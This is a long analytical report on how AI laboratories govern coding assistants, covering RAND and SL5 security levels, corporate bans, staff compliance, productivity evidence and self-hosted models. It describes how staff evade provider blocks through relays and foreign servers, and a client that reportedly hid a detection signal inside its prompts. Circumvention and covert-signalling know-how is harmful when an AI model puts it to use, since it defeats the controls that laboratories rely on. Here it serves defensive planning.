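Only the ISL4 row contains a rule about coding assistants. Under the detailed benchmark, developers working with sensitive insights may not use external cloud assistants that communicate with third-party vendors. A model in the laboratory's own datacentre therefore meets the rule, and staff who never handle sensitive insights can keep using an outside provider. The overview of that level describes the measure more broadly as the "disallowance of nonlocal AI code assistants", which could suggest that the model has to run on the developer's own machine.

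At ISL2 it is less clear whether requests to a model provider are allowed. The report's examples of insecure channels are text messages, personal email and unmanaged messaging apps. An encrypted connection under the laboratory's own contract is not much like these, but a researcher's personal account with the same provider is. A reasonable reading is that ISL2 permits an outside assistant through the laboratory's account and rules out personal logins.

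ISL3 leaves less room for an outside assistant. If the training code carries a restrictive label, software that enforces the label could stop the assistant's client from opening the file, and software that monitors outgoing transfers could block the request. A laboratory could approve the provider as a destination, but it would then be making an exception to its own classification rules for the material that most needs them. It is simpler to let an outside assistant read only code with a low label.

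Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the compartments with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's training recipe depends on that data. With no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can see. At ISL1 she opens the other team's repository and reads it. At ISL2 that team's head sends her a summary. At ISL3 a researcher cleared for the recipe writes a sanitised version, and the transfer sets off an alert because it is the first between the two compartments. By ISL4 two people have to approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At ISL5 she does not know who works on the recipe, and the summary reaches her on removable media.

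Adding an assistant to the story shows where the arrangement could fail. At ISL1 her agent can open the recipe as easily as she can, and if an outside provider hosts its model, the agent's next request sends the recipe to that provider. From ISL2 upwards an agent running under her account can read only what she can, but an internal assistant that has indexed the entire codebase under its own permissions could show her the recipe. At ISL4 the RAND researchers want laboratories to reduce or eliminate services that several sensitive compartments share. A single company-wide assistant would be such a service, so a laboratory at that level would probably need a separate index, and perhaps a separate copy of the assistant, for each compartment.

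### Choosing different levels for weights and insights

A laboratory that aims for WSL4 and ISL2, the combination in RAND's example, protects its weights from most state operations but its insights only from capable individuals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a laboratory may do this because it judges its weights more likely to be targeted. Another reason is that strict rules for insights affect nearly everybody's working day, while strict rules for weights affect only a few servers and the people who use them. The RAND researchers therefore expect rules for insights to conflict more sharply with productivity.

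Protecting insights at a higher level than weights makes little sense, because the insight levels build on the weight levels. A laboratory that wants ISL4 should expect to need WSL4 as well.

The rule against outside assistants is among the measures that RAND adds specifically for insights, so it does not apply to a laboratory at WSL4 and ISL2. Such a laboratory could keep every client out of the enclave and let researchers elsewhere call an outside provider, and both choices would fit its chosen levels. In doing so, it would accept that a state able to break into the provider could read the laboratory's code.

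Some laboratories may underestimate the harm that concession can do them. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that a stolen technique can also help an attacker plan better-informed sabotage of the company that lost it. The SL5 drafters list the weights as assets to protect, along with research and software that would help an adversary build comparable models.

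A laboratory can use different insight levels for different teams, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues start from a particular insight and a particular attacker. For example, it can apply the ISL4 rule to the team that holds the training recipe and the ISL2 rule to the team that builds internal dashboards. This only works if the two teams' code is separate, since an agent with access to a shared repository can read both.

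Companies' public commitments have tended towards the lower levels. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo, a co-author of both RAND reports, criticised Google DeepMind for planning to raise security only to SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures for models with comparable biological or chemical risks. He was judging the versions in force in 2025, and his criticism concerned the overall level of protection, not developer tools. On RAND's scale, a company that also stopped at SL2 for its insights would have no reason to forbid an outside assistant.

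Nevo offers two explanations for why companies underinvest in security. They bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on protection falls behind competitors that do not. Both apply to assistants, since the laboratory itself loses research time under a strict rule, while much of the damage from a stolen technique may fall on other people.

### Whether the strict rules are workable

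The main argument for strictness is that insights are small, so limits on the volume of data sent out do not protect them. If a laboratory expects a state to attack the provider, the surest control is to send the provider nothing. Isolated facilities also take years to build, so a laboratory that waits for proof of an attack before building one will be too late.

The main objection is that such rules change how people do research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree. They expect noticeable constraints at ISL3, though no worse than those defence contractors already work under, and they think ISL4 and ISL5 would fundamentally reshape an organisation. They found that their experts agreed about more than it seemed, since the experts generally did not dispute either the need for strong security or the disruption it would cause. They disagreed over whether a given organisation's insights justified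 that disruption.

The SL5 draft requires every point of access to the network to be inside a hardened room with no windows and no wireless devices. Only people with the highest clearance, designed for custodians of the weights, may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Read literally, this means that a researcher who wants to fix a test with an internal assistant needs either a custodian's clearance or a custodian sitting nearby. If that is the intent, these rules would slow research far more than losing an outside assistant would.

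The objection is weaker for assistants alone, because both documents ban from the wider network only those that depend on an outside company. A laboratory loses the difference in quality between the best model it could buy and the best one it can host. A developer of leading models might lose very little, while a company with valuable weights but a mediocre coding model would lose more. Either would lose more under a complete ban.

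Thiergart and colleagues answer the general objection partly through the layout, which applies the strictest code rules only in the enclaves and leaves the wider network free for quick experiments. They accept that some requirements depart significantly from current practice, but argue that this level of security needs bold measures. They expect to adapt the requirements to the industry and say that new evidence may change them.

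Their other answer is that they aim to let a laboratory prepare now and switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to. The SL5 Task Force web page gives three to six months. Nevo similarly argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress. This is a fair answer about the preparation, but it does not address what research will be like once a laboratory has disconnected its network. The drafters have little to say about that yet. Three of them are recruiting researchers through MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, and one of their listed projects involves building an isolated network and "benchmarking researcher productivity". According to a profile on the MATS site, the team is also prototyping mock SL5 datacentres with frontier laboratories, which could eventually produce measurements.

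Until those exist, the evidence for a strict rule is stronger in the enclave than on the wider network. Keeping agents out of the enclave restricts relatively few people and protects the model weights, which a thief could use immediately. Cutting off outside providers everywhere is justified only if the laboratory expects a state to try to steal its techniques.

A laboratory that is unsure where to allow assistants can still prepare. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to chief information security officers, proposes steps that barely affect developers, such as recording, with employees' consent, which internet domains they use. This record would show which teams rely on an outside provider's assistant and how heavily. The laboratory could then try an internal model with those teams before it had to disconnect anyone.

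### The rule for each zone

The table applies both documents to the zones of a typical laboratory. Only RAND's ISL4 rule is explicitly about assistants. The other entries are inferences from the rules on code, data and network connections.

| Zone | What a thief could find | Rule implied by the SL5 draft | Rule implied by RAND's insight levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | Weights, and techniques that the weights reveal | No assistant client; the model may run here under signed software | No rule specific to this zone; RAND's weight levels govern it |
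| Confined machines for experiments | Unpublished techniques in the code under test | Agents may write and run unreviewed code, with limited privileges and no outside connection | As for workstations; from ISL3, labels can limit which files an agent reads |
| Researchers' workstations | Source code, notebooks and results | Approved clients only, with the model inside the network | ISL1 and ISL2: an outside provider, through the laboratory's account. ISL3: an outside provider for code with a low label. ISL4: an internal model for sensitive work. ISL5: an internal model within the compartment |
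| Staging area for outside data | Little of the laboratory's own, but attackers can plant text here | Nothing passes inward before screening, so an assistant here should have no access to protected code | From ISL3, a separate environment for unknown outside code |
| Office laptops | Whatever staff type or paste | An outside assistant is possible, because the laptop has no path to protected information | ISL2: no sensitive insights through personal accounts. ISL4: no outside assistant for developers of sensitive insights. ISL5: no insights on these machines at all |

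## Banning assistants: what a ban stops, costs and misses

A laboratory may want to keep assistants out of a zone or stop them from calling an outside provider. Companies use the word "ban" for four different ways of doing this. They write a rule, block the providers' network addresses, remove assistant clients from company machines, or prohibit interactive coding in a zone, as the SL5 draft does in weight enclaves. Some of these measures fail without anyone noticing.

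### Four kinds of ban

The entries in this table are inferences from how clients and networks work. Real bans often combine several rows.

| Measure | What it stops | What gets round it | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Use by staff who know the rule and follow it, on any device | A personal account; an assistant inside an editor that nobody thinks of as an AI tool | Often it doesn't, until code turns up where it should not be |
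| Address block | Requests from the laboratory's network to listed providers | A relay server, a phone, a provider missing from the list | Refused connections in the firewall's log; steady uploads to an unfamiliar address |
| Client removal | Agents that run commands on managed machines | A chat page in the browser; a home-made client; an update that adds an agent to an approved editor | Unlisted programs in a software inventory |
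| No interactive coding in the zone | Every unapproved program, whether a person or a model wrote it | AI-written code that passes approval; exemptions | A growing list of exemptions |

The researcher in the earlier example had a failing learning-rate test and thirty unpublished lines of code. A written rule keeps those lines inside the research environment only if the researcher obeys it. An address block makes the agent's first request fail, but the researcher could still retype the function into a chat page on a phone in a few minutes.

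An address block also needs upkeep. If a laboratory rents computers from a cloud company that also hosts Claude, it has to block the model service there without blocking the company's other services. A developer can also get around the block with a relay, a rented server elsewhere that passes requests on. Relayed traffic still has a recognisable pattern. The 30-request session described earlier sent about 100 kB with each request and would mostly get short replies, whereas ordinary web browsing downloads far more than it uploads.

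Removing client software deals with agents that use a model on the researcher's own machine, which can still run commands when provider addresses are blocked. But it is hard to decide what counts as a client. *Generative AI in Software Development*, a June 2026 review by eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large IT systems for security and justice, distinguishes assistants built into ordinary code editors, editors designed around a model, and autonomous agents. Products move between these groups, as GitHub Copilot has, so an extension that a laboratory approved years ago may since have gained the ability to run commands.

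A ban on interactive coding does not require detecting AI assistants, because the machines run only approved programs. This also blocks people's own quick scripts. AI-written code can still enter the zone if someone produces it elsewhere and gets it approved. Reviewers need to know when code was produced this way. eu-LISA cites a controlled experiment in which the number of vulnerabilities rose by 37.6 percent after five rounds of prompting a model to improve its code.

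### Bans over leaked code

The first wave of bans came in 2023. Samsung banned ChatGPT after three leaks of code and meeting notes in 20 days, according to *AI-förbud sprider sig bland techjättarna*, an article on the Swedish business news site Dagens PS. Around the same time, Apple banned ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and Amazon, Verizon and some large banks introduced their own bans.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has issued two such bans, which shows how a ban can become outdated. In May 2025 its security and risk control department told staff that the company would begin phasing out third-party AI development tools, including the editors Cursor and Windsurf, from 30 June, citing possible data leaks. According to TMTPost's *ByteDance to Ban Third-Party AI Coding Tools, Promotes In-House Trae IDE* (2025), the replacement was Trae, a code editor that ByteDance had launched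 that March. Trae runs on the company's own model, with versions of DeepSeek's models as alternatives.

The second rule became public in November 2026 through a leaked notice. *消息称字节将大面积限制员工使用Claude、Codex等外部AI工具* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology), reports that ByteDance is blocking outside AI tools from every code repository and every document in its office software, Feishu, that is graded L4. The block includes accounts that employees pay for themselves. L4 appears to be a sensitivity label, since Hong Dingkun, the executive who answered employees' questions, said that a leak of content at L3 or above would have very serious consequences. Staff may still use personal accounts for public work information and in private life, according to an unnamed insider cited in *字节跳动限制外部AI工具访问内部资料* (2026), from the outlet 界面 (Jiemian).

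The 2025 rule applied to a category of product, while the 2026 rule applies to material, so it does not go out of date when a new assistant appears. It does depend on somebody having labelled every repository correctly, and on how the company enforces it, which the press accounts do not explain. If the repository server only refuses connections from outside AI accounts, a developer could still open an agent on a laptop that already has a copy of the code. The reported block also starts at L4, although Hong described a leak of L3 material as very serious too.

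### Bans for other reasons

Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, banned Claude Code in July 2026 because it distrusted the client software. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) quotes an internal notice that listed the program as high-risk software because of "back-door risks" and barred staff from using it in the office from 10 July. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published that article, but Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026) reports that an insider also confirmed the ban to a separate publication.

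A Reddit user had taken Claude Code apart and described hidden code in it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code after an alleged hidden China-detection backdoor*, the program looked for a proxy. If it found one, it checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi and compared the proxy's address with a list of Chinese domains and AI laboratories. It encoded the result by changing the date format and one punctuation character in the instructions sent to Anthropic with each prompt. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, called this an experiment to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic merged a change removing the code on 1 July, the day after the Reddit post.

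Alibaba had other reasons to ban Claude Code. In June, Anthropic had accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude, which Alibaba denied. Alibaba also sells a coding platform, Qoder, and told staff to switch to it. Even so, the hidden code is a fair argument for inspecting client software. The code put its signal inside an ordinary request to the model, so a laboratory that monitored only the client's separate metrics traffic would have missed it.

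In June 2026, Meta limited its engineers' use of Claude Code and Codex to keep the tools' outputs out of its training data, according to The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex*, which cites internal documents obtained by The Information. Meta also temporarily halted some work with the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use model outputs to build competing systems, and a memo warned of serious escalations with partner companies if outputs entered the training data. Rising costs were part of Meta's motive for relying less on outside tools, and it is building its own assistant, MetaCode. Meta has not confirmed how many teams the limits cover. Business Today's *Meta restricts employee access to Anthropic Claude Code, OpenAI’s Codex* reports that engineers in the Applied AI team must get approval before using the tools.

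A laboratory that trains models on its own code can end up training them on an outside assistant's output. The assistant writes a function, a researcher commits it, and months later the repository goes into a training set. A zero-retention contract doesn't prevent this, because it limits what the provider keeps, and this text went from the provider to the laboratory. The laboratory can mark AI-written code and filter it out, keep outside assistants away from the teams that prepare training data, or have those teams use its own model.

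Google and Microsoft have steered staff towards their own products. In June 2025 a Google vice-president, Megan Kacholia, told software engineers to use only internal models for coding and to get approval before using outside AI tools for other work. Sakshi Post's *Google Tells Staff to Get Approval Before Using External AI Coding Tools* reported that the internal platform, Cider, ran models trained on Google's own technical data, and that half of its users opened it weekly. Using a model trained this way keeps code from outsiders, but the model could still leak one team's work to another.

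Microsoft is reportedly moving developers from Claude Code to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool to save money and reduce the number of products it supports. According to ABP Live's *Alibaba Employees Can No Longer Use Claude Code*, developers will still be able to choose Anthropic's models there. A laboratory that made the same switch for security reasons would change the client without settling where its code is sent.

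Nearly everything known about these company rules comes from leaked memos and unnamed employees. The dates and replacement products are fairly reliable, since several outlets agree on them. The stated reasons are less reliable, because Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and ByteDance all gain when their staff use their employer's own product. Hong denied that this was the motive for ByteDance's 2026 rule, telling employees that banning the alternatives works very badly as a way to make people use a product.

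### A ban on part of the code

IronCore Labs, a small company that sells data-protection software, lets its engineers give an entire repository to an outside model only if the code is open source. For private repositories, they may ask an outside model about an error or send it a small snippet, but they may not let an outside agent work through the files. For agent work on private code, they use a shared machine that runs mid-sized open-weight models. Walsh, who sets out the full rule in *AI Coding Agents*, says this machine handles "quite a few tasks, but not all".

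The company's main reason is that it must work out what an intruder saw. If someone steals an employee's login to an ordinary service, IronCore can usually establish which records that login could reach and whom to warn. Once an agent has copied files into prompts, histories and logs at a provider, the company may never know what is there. An AI laboratory would face the same uncertainty after a break-in at its provider, and would have to assume the thieves had everything its researchers had worked on.

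IronCore has built some of the rule into its tools. Engineers share a customised version of Claude Code that reminds them to use the private model when the current project is not open source. It also blocks certain destructive commands and cloud administration tools, requires approval before every push to a repository, and disables the option to skip permission prompts. Engineers can ignore the reminder, so it is weaker than the other controls. Staff may not connect Anthropic's web version of Claude Code to the company's GitHub account, because that would give it access to private repositories.

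IronCore's allowance for small snippets suits a company whose private code is valuable mainly as a whole. Walsh worries about someone using the code to build a competing product, and a competitor would need most of it to do that. An AI laboratory's most valuable technique may be only thirty lines long, short enough to count as a small snippet. A researcher could follow the rule and still send the learning-rate schedule to an outside provider with the question "why does this fail?" A laboratory that borrowed the rule would need to drop the snippet allowance for repositories that hold sensitive techniques, but could keep it for web tools and dashboards.

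The rule also restricts some staff more than others. Walsh writes that marketing employees are hardly restricted, because their drafts will be public anyway, while people in finance and personnel have few chances to use AI at all. At a laboratory, the researchers who work most closely with the training recipe would face the same limits as IronCore's finance staff.

### Whether staff comply

ByteDance's first rule seems not to have ended the use of outside tools. Although the company had announced a ban and bought a replacement, it was still writing rules about employees' personal subscriptions to Claude and Codex some sixteen months after the phase-out began. The company may have allowed some of that use, so the second rule does not prove that staff disobeyed the first.

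Anthropic has had similar trouble with its own restrictions. It does not sell to companies under Chinese control, yet Claude Code became popular among Chinese programmers. According to People Matters' *Alibaba tells employees to stop using Claude Code*, a person familiar with Alibaba's directive told Reuters that individual developers get round the restrictions by routing their traffic through servers they set up in the United States. The same source thought companies were easier to control because they worry more about breaking rules. Companies have also got round the restrictions, however. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* cites a Financial Times report that Ant Financial and ByteDance reached the product through cloud services, subsidiaries in Singapore or private network connections.

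These episodes show that determined developers can get past an address block, though we can't tell from them what share of staff would try. A laboratory's employees also have more to lose than an anonymous programmer, and managed machines make a relay harder to set up. But eu-LISA cites a Stack Overflow survey of nearly 50,000 developers in which more than 80 percent used AI tools in their work, although 46 percent distrusted the tools' accuracy. Developers who keep using tools they don't fully trust probably find them convenient, and a memo banning the tools may not be enough to stop them.

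A ban that some researchers ignore can leave a laboratory worse off than allowing the assistant would have. Suppose that 200 researchers use an outside assistant through the laboratory's account, under zero data retention. The laboratory then bans it, and 190 comply, but the other ten continue on personal plans, which the laboratory's terms do not cover. At the rate of use assumed earlier, those ten would send 2 GB a day, fifty times the size of a million-line repository. Even a tenth of that would be several times the repository's size. The ban has cut the traffic by 95 percent, which helps against an intruder who is reading requests as they arrive. But the provider now stores text it would have deleted before, and the laboratory has no log of it.

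A laboratory that bans assistants needs a way to check whether people comply. The easiest is to read the firewall's record of refused connections. Many refused connections from one team probably mean that the team needs a better replacement for the banned tools. An amnesty for people who report what they have already sent to external models may be more useful than punishment, because the laboratory can then decide which techniques to treat as exposed.

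### What a ban costs

Under a ban, researchers lose whatever the assistant would have added, minus whatever its replacement supplies. Neither amount is well known, and the evidence on how much assistants add has changed as the tools have changed.

eu-LISA's review found that studies based on artificial programming tasks generally show a gain, while studies of real work are more mixed. In 2025 Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. Using AI assistants made them about 19 percent less efficient. Random assignment matters here because developers who choose to use an assistant may differ from those who don't, or may choose it for the tasks that suit it. One experienced programmer who tried to replicate the study on his own work came out about 21 percent less efficient.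 He also looked for the effect in public data and found no significant increase since 2022 in new phone apps or public code repositories.

The trial tested the tools of early 2025, before the large vendors released their agents that May, so it is weak evidence about what a laboratory would lose by banning assistants now. Its participants were also experienced, as many but not all laboratory researchers are. eu-LISA concludes that the gains are real but uneven. Junior developers benefit most, standardised work benefits more than complex problems, and senior staff lose some of the benefit because they have to review code that their colleagues did not fully understand. It adds that any such conclusion will soon be out of date.

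Developers' own reports are also mixed. In a 2025 survey of 609 developers by Qodo, a company that sells an AI coding assistant, nearly half said that the tools had a minimal positive effect, no effect or a negative effect on their productivity. Google supplies its engineers with its own assistant, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, estimated in July 2025 that AI had made them about 10 percent more productive. Both companies have a commercial interest in such tools, and Pichai's figure is an estimate rather than a measurement.

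If assistants made a 200-person research staff 10 percent more productive across all its work, banning them without a replacement would lose the output of 20 people. If the gain applied only to writing code, and that took half of everyone's time, the loss would be the output of 10 people. An internal model that kept three-quarters of the benefit would cut that loss to the output of two or three people. If the METR result still held for these researchers, the ban would save time.

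None of this evidence measures research inside a restricted environment, where there are reasons to expect different results. A laboratory's training code is unpublished and uses internal libraries, so an outside model has been trained on less code resembling it than code resembling a popular open-source project. That would reduce the assistant's value. But researchers also write many short scripts to plot results or test an idea, and these are close to the standardised work where eu-LISA expects gains. Writing an experiment's code an hour faster changes little if the experiment then has to wait two days for free machines.

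Before deciding, a laboratory can measure how much a ban would slow its researchers. It could randomly assign researchers on a low-sensitivity project to use an outside assistant, an internal one or none, then compare how long similar tasks take. With a few dozen people the results would be rough, but they would apply to the laboratory's own code and the options it is considering. Asking participants how much time they saved would not be enough, because their estimates can be wrong.

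### When a ban is still the right choice

The case for a ban is strongest in the weight enclave, where few people work and approved software covers most of the machines' tasks. Banning interactive coding fits there because it also restrains people with bad intentions, whom a rule about assistants would not affect.

A laboratory that adopts RAND's ISL4 rule against outside assistants on its wider research network should also block the assistants' network addresses and have an internal model ready on the day the ban starts. If the internal model will take months, the laboratory can start by applying the ban only to its most sensitive repositories, so that fewer people have a reason to look for a workaround.

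A ban on a single product is reasonable when the problem lies in that product. Alibaba's notice of 2 July took effect eight days later, which is fast enough for a suspect client and gives people time to finish work that depends on it. The laboratory should state what would lift the ban, such as an inspection of a new version, or the product will probably stay banned long after the fault is fixed.

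A lab can also ban assistants temporarily after an incident, while staff work out what an agent sent and to whom. The client's saved transcripts are useful evidence, and removing the client may delete them, so the security team should copy them first.

The weakest choice is a written ban across the whole research network, with no replacement tools and no monitoring. It takes tools away from the most careful researchers and does little to stop the careless ones. If the thirty lines do leave through somebody's personal account, the laboratory will have no record of it.

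## Hosting the assistant's model inside the boundary

Researchers are more likely to follow a ban on outside assistants when they have a good alternative, and the obvious one is a model that the laboratory runs itself. The researcher with the failing learning-rate test can then start an agent as before. The client still sends the thirty unpublished lines with nearly every request, but to a server in the laboratory's own datacentre.

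### Where the model comes from

A laboratory that trains strong models could use one of its own as the assistant's model. Google's engineers code with internal models, and ByteDance built its editor around its own models. Using an internal model also avoids the problem Meta ran into, since no outside contract bars the laboratory from training on its own assistant's output. However, the assistant's weights may be the ones the laboratory most wants to protect, which limits where the model can run.

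A laboratory without a good coding model can download an open-weight one. The best-documented example of an organisation doing this is Revolut, a British digital bank. It began hosting GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in April 2026, according to Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un’AI cinese installata in casa*. David Abitbol, who runs Revolut's AI infrastructure, described the system at a New York conference in October. It runs on 56 Nvidia B200 accelerator chips and serves about 2,000 engineers, according to the organiser's summary, AI Engineer's *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (2026). Nearly every figure about Revolut comes from Abitbol's own talks.

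Revolut's model is "self-hosted" only in a loose sense. CzechCrunch's *Revolut vyměnil Claude za čínské modely* reports that the chips are dedicated to Revolut and located in the United States, but that Abitbol did not say whether the bank owns or rents them. Revolut's router also sends tasks that involve images to Gemini or GPT, because GLM reads only text, according to the Russian news report *Британская финтех-компания Revolut сократила затраты на ИИ-кодинг в 10 раз* (2026). Renting chips and sending images to outside models may suit a bank. If an AI laboratory did the same, a cloud company's staff would administer the machines that process its code, and its router would send screenshots of its training dashboards to a competitor.

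The rarest arrangement is running another company's closed model on the customer's own servers, and the usual example is weakly supported. 9to5Mac quotes Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg reporter with many sources at Apple, as saying on the talk show TBPN that Apple has "custom versions of Claude running on their own servers internally". Jacobs dates the clip to 29 January 2026 in *Apple's hidden AI partner*, an article labelled "Rumor mill". The published accounts trace back to that one remark, and neither Apple nor Anthropic appears to have confirmed it. *Claude at Apple* (2026) relays a report that Apple accidentally left guidance files for Claude in an update of its Support app. The files suggest that Apple's developers use Claude, but they don't show where it runs.

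Reports from November make it less clear whether Apple runs Claude on its own machines. ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs* relays a Bloomberg report from unnamed sources that Apple had cut some engineers' daily AI budgets from $300 to $200, and that some teams were told to use cheaper or locally hosted models. The cuts would apply to outside models such as Claude. A daily budget in dollars suggests a metered service, although Apple could also pay by use under a licence to run Claude on its own machines. Hale (2026), in *Apple set to slash employee AI token spending*, names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as tools that Apple's staff may use.

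Apple may well have such a deal, but a laboratory should not plan on getting one. Anthropic's documentation lists four hosts for Claude, and none is a customer's own server. A vendor would also be placing its weights in a competitor's building, so it would want hardware that stops the competitor from reading them. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current chips fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the protection of the chip's memory depends partly on the host computer's processor, and the manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks.

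### Setting it up

CodeRefinery's *Running Local LLMs for Coding*, a guide for researchers who program, divides a local assistant into an editor with an assistant extension, a model runner, and the model file. The runner loads the model and answers requests over HTTP. In the guide, all three parts are on one laptop. A laboratory uses the same parts but moves the runner and the model to shared servers, roughly as follows.

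1. Staff download the official release into a staging area, record a cryptographic hash (a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file) and copy the weights inward. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code when a program loads them, so staff should refuse those and read any loading script that comes with the weights.
2. Inference servers load the weights. They have no reason to open a connection to the internet, so the firewall can refuse all of them.
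3. An internal model API sits in front of the servers, checks who is calling and spreads the load. CodeRefinery warns that Ollama, a popular model runner, accepts requests only from its own machine by default, and that nobody should open it to a network without authentication.
4. Administrators set the clients' model address to the internal API and lock the setting. If they also block the outside providers' addresses, a client with the wrong setting fails visibly.
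5. Administrators turn off the client's other traffic, including metrics, error reports, feedback and surveys. In Claude Code, the check that sends hostnames to Anthropic before a web fetch has its own switch.
6. Updates come from a mirror, an internal copy of the vendor's distribution server to which staff add each new version after checking it. Editor extensions and tool servers need the same treatment, because a client with an internal model can still load an extension that calls an outside one.

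The last two steps are easy to forget because the assistant works without them. Even if a laboratory hosts the model correctly, the client may still upload a whole session when a researcher types the feedback command. With a fallback route like Revolut's, the laboratory also has to decide whether to host an additional model that reads images or let those requests fail.

### How many machines it takes

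Memory determines the smallest server that can host the model. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, which occupy 1.05 TB when stored at one byte each. *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (Digital Matters, 2026) says the model needs an eight-accelerator server with more than a terabyte of accelerator memory. Eight accelerators with 192 GB each provide 1.54 TB, which leaves about 490 GB after the weights are loaded.

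Most of the remaining memory goes to the prompt cache, which holds earlier results for each conversation. TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'* reports that Revolut needs 6 to 26 GB per user, on top of about 380 GB for the model. If a larger model needed the same amount per user, one server could hold conversations for 18 to 80 users, and 200 researchers working at once would need three to eleven servers.

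Speed gives a second estimate. The 200 researchers in the running example send 10 billion input tokens a day, an average of 116,000 a second over 24 hours. If they all work the same eight hours, the rate rises to about 347,000 during those hours. In the 30-request session, only about 5 percent of the text sent was new, so at that rate the servers have to process about 18,000 new tokens a second and can reuse earlier results for the rest. Reuse works only if each request returns to a server that holds its conversation, so the internal API has to record which server that is.

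*GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar*, from the AI hardware benchmarking firm SemiAnalysis, gives a cost of $0.09 per million tokens for running GLM-5.3 on recorded agent sessions. That figure is for B200 chips at $1.73 an hour each, which implies about 5,300 tokens a second per chip. At that rate, the working-hours load needs 65 chips, or just over eight servers. This assumes that the benchmark's sessions reuse as much text as the researchers' do.

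Revolut's experience suggests a somewhat higher number. Xataka's *Revolut pasa de Claude Code o Codex* reports that Revolut's 56 chips handled more than eight requests a second. The researchers in the example send about 14 a second, which would take 97 chips, or about twelve servers, if the requests were of similar size. A trillion-parameter model would not necessarily need more, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Spheron, a company that rents out accelerators, says GLM-5.3 has about 743 billion parameters, with 39 billion active at a time. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active number has more influence on its speed.

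At $1.73 a chip-hour, between 65 and 97 chips would cost $1.0 million to $1.5 million a year, or roughly $5,000 to $7,400 per researcher. The $1.73 rate is what a large cloud company pays when it owns its chips, so a smaller buyer should expect to pay more. Spheron's on-demand price for the older H200 chip is nearly $4.90 an hour. CzechCrunch reports Abitbol's claim that some Revolut engineers had been spending between $1,000 and $10,000 a month on their AI assistant. His figure of a tenfold saving leaves out cloud, staff and monitoring costs, according to an analysis that CzechCrunch cites. For a company that trains frontier models on tens of thousands of accelerators, a hundred more would be a very small addition.

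A usable service may need tuning as well as enough chips. In June, Revolut's engineers waited more than ten seconds for a response at four requests a second. After tuning, the same chips responded in under 1.8 seconds at twice that load. According to Xataka, the changes included storing the weights at four bits per parameter rather than eight, which saved about 40 percent of the chips' capacity, and limiting each conversation to 256,000 tokens, although GLM accepts a million. Revolut also monitored how often the servers could reuse earlier results, and processed input separately from generating output. Abitbol said engineers start complaining once the wait passes five seconds. At a laboratory, some of those engineers would go back to a personal account with an outside provider, which would weaken the ban the internal model was meant to support.

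### When the assistant is the protected model

An open-weight assistant can run anywhere on the research network because its weights are already public. If researchers want to use a laboratory's strongest unreleased model as their assistant, that model has to stay in the weight enclave, while their clients run outside it.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows the assistant's model to run inside the boundary. It describes an enclave boundary that lets tested code in and lets outside systems call the model through an API. The researcher's client sends the conversation in, the model processes it inside the enclave, and the reply comes out. Hardware on the outbound link limits how fast data can leave, whatever the software on either side does, so the limit holds even if an intruder has taken over the inference servers undetected.

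This arrangement works because an assistant receives far more text than it produces. The 40 GB a day that the researchers' clients send now flows into the enclave, where the cap does not apply. An agent's reply is often a command or a small edit. At 250 tokens of four bytes each, a reply is 1 kB, and 400,000 replies come to 400 MB a day. A 1 TB checkpoint equals 2,500 days of that output, or nearly seven years. RAND assumes a well-resourced state operation spends about a year on an attack, and the strongest class of attacker it considers spends several years.

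A real cap would give less protection than that, because hardware limits the rate and researchers don't work around the clock. Sending 400 MB in eight hours takes about 14 kB a second, and a thief who could use a link of that speed day and night would get 1.2 GB out each day. The table shows how long it would take to send out a 1 TB checkpoint at different outbound volumes.

| Outbound volume the cap allows | What it corresponds to | Time to send 1 TB |
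|---|---|---|
| 400 MB a day | Exactly the replies 200 researchers need | 2,500 days |
| 1.2 GB a day | A link sized for working hours but open all night | 833 days |
| 4 GB a day | Ten times as much output, because replies are longer or agents more numerous | 250 days |
| 40 GB a day | A hundred times as much output | 25 days |

Demand also comes in bursts. If the laboratory sets the link speed at four times the working-hours average to avoid delays at peak times, the 833 days fall to about 208. It can recover most of the loss by also capping total bytes per day, preferably in the same hardware.

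All of this assumes, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, that the protected weights are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. Where that isn't true, they say, a laboratory needs other controls. The assumption could fail in ordinary use. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and if that averaged 2,250 tokens and crossed the boundary with each reply, the outbound volume would be ten times higher. Agents would also increase the volume. In the nearly automated laboratories that the drafters have in mind, agents might send a hundred times as many requests as 200 people do, so the cap is weakest in the situation for which they designed the standard.

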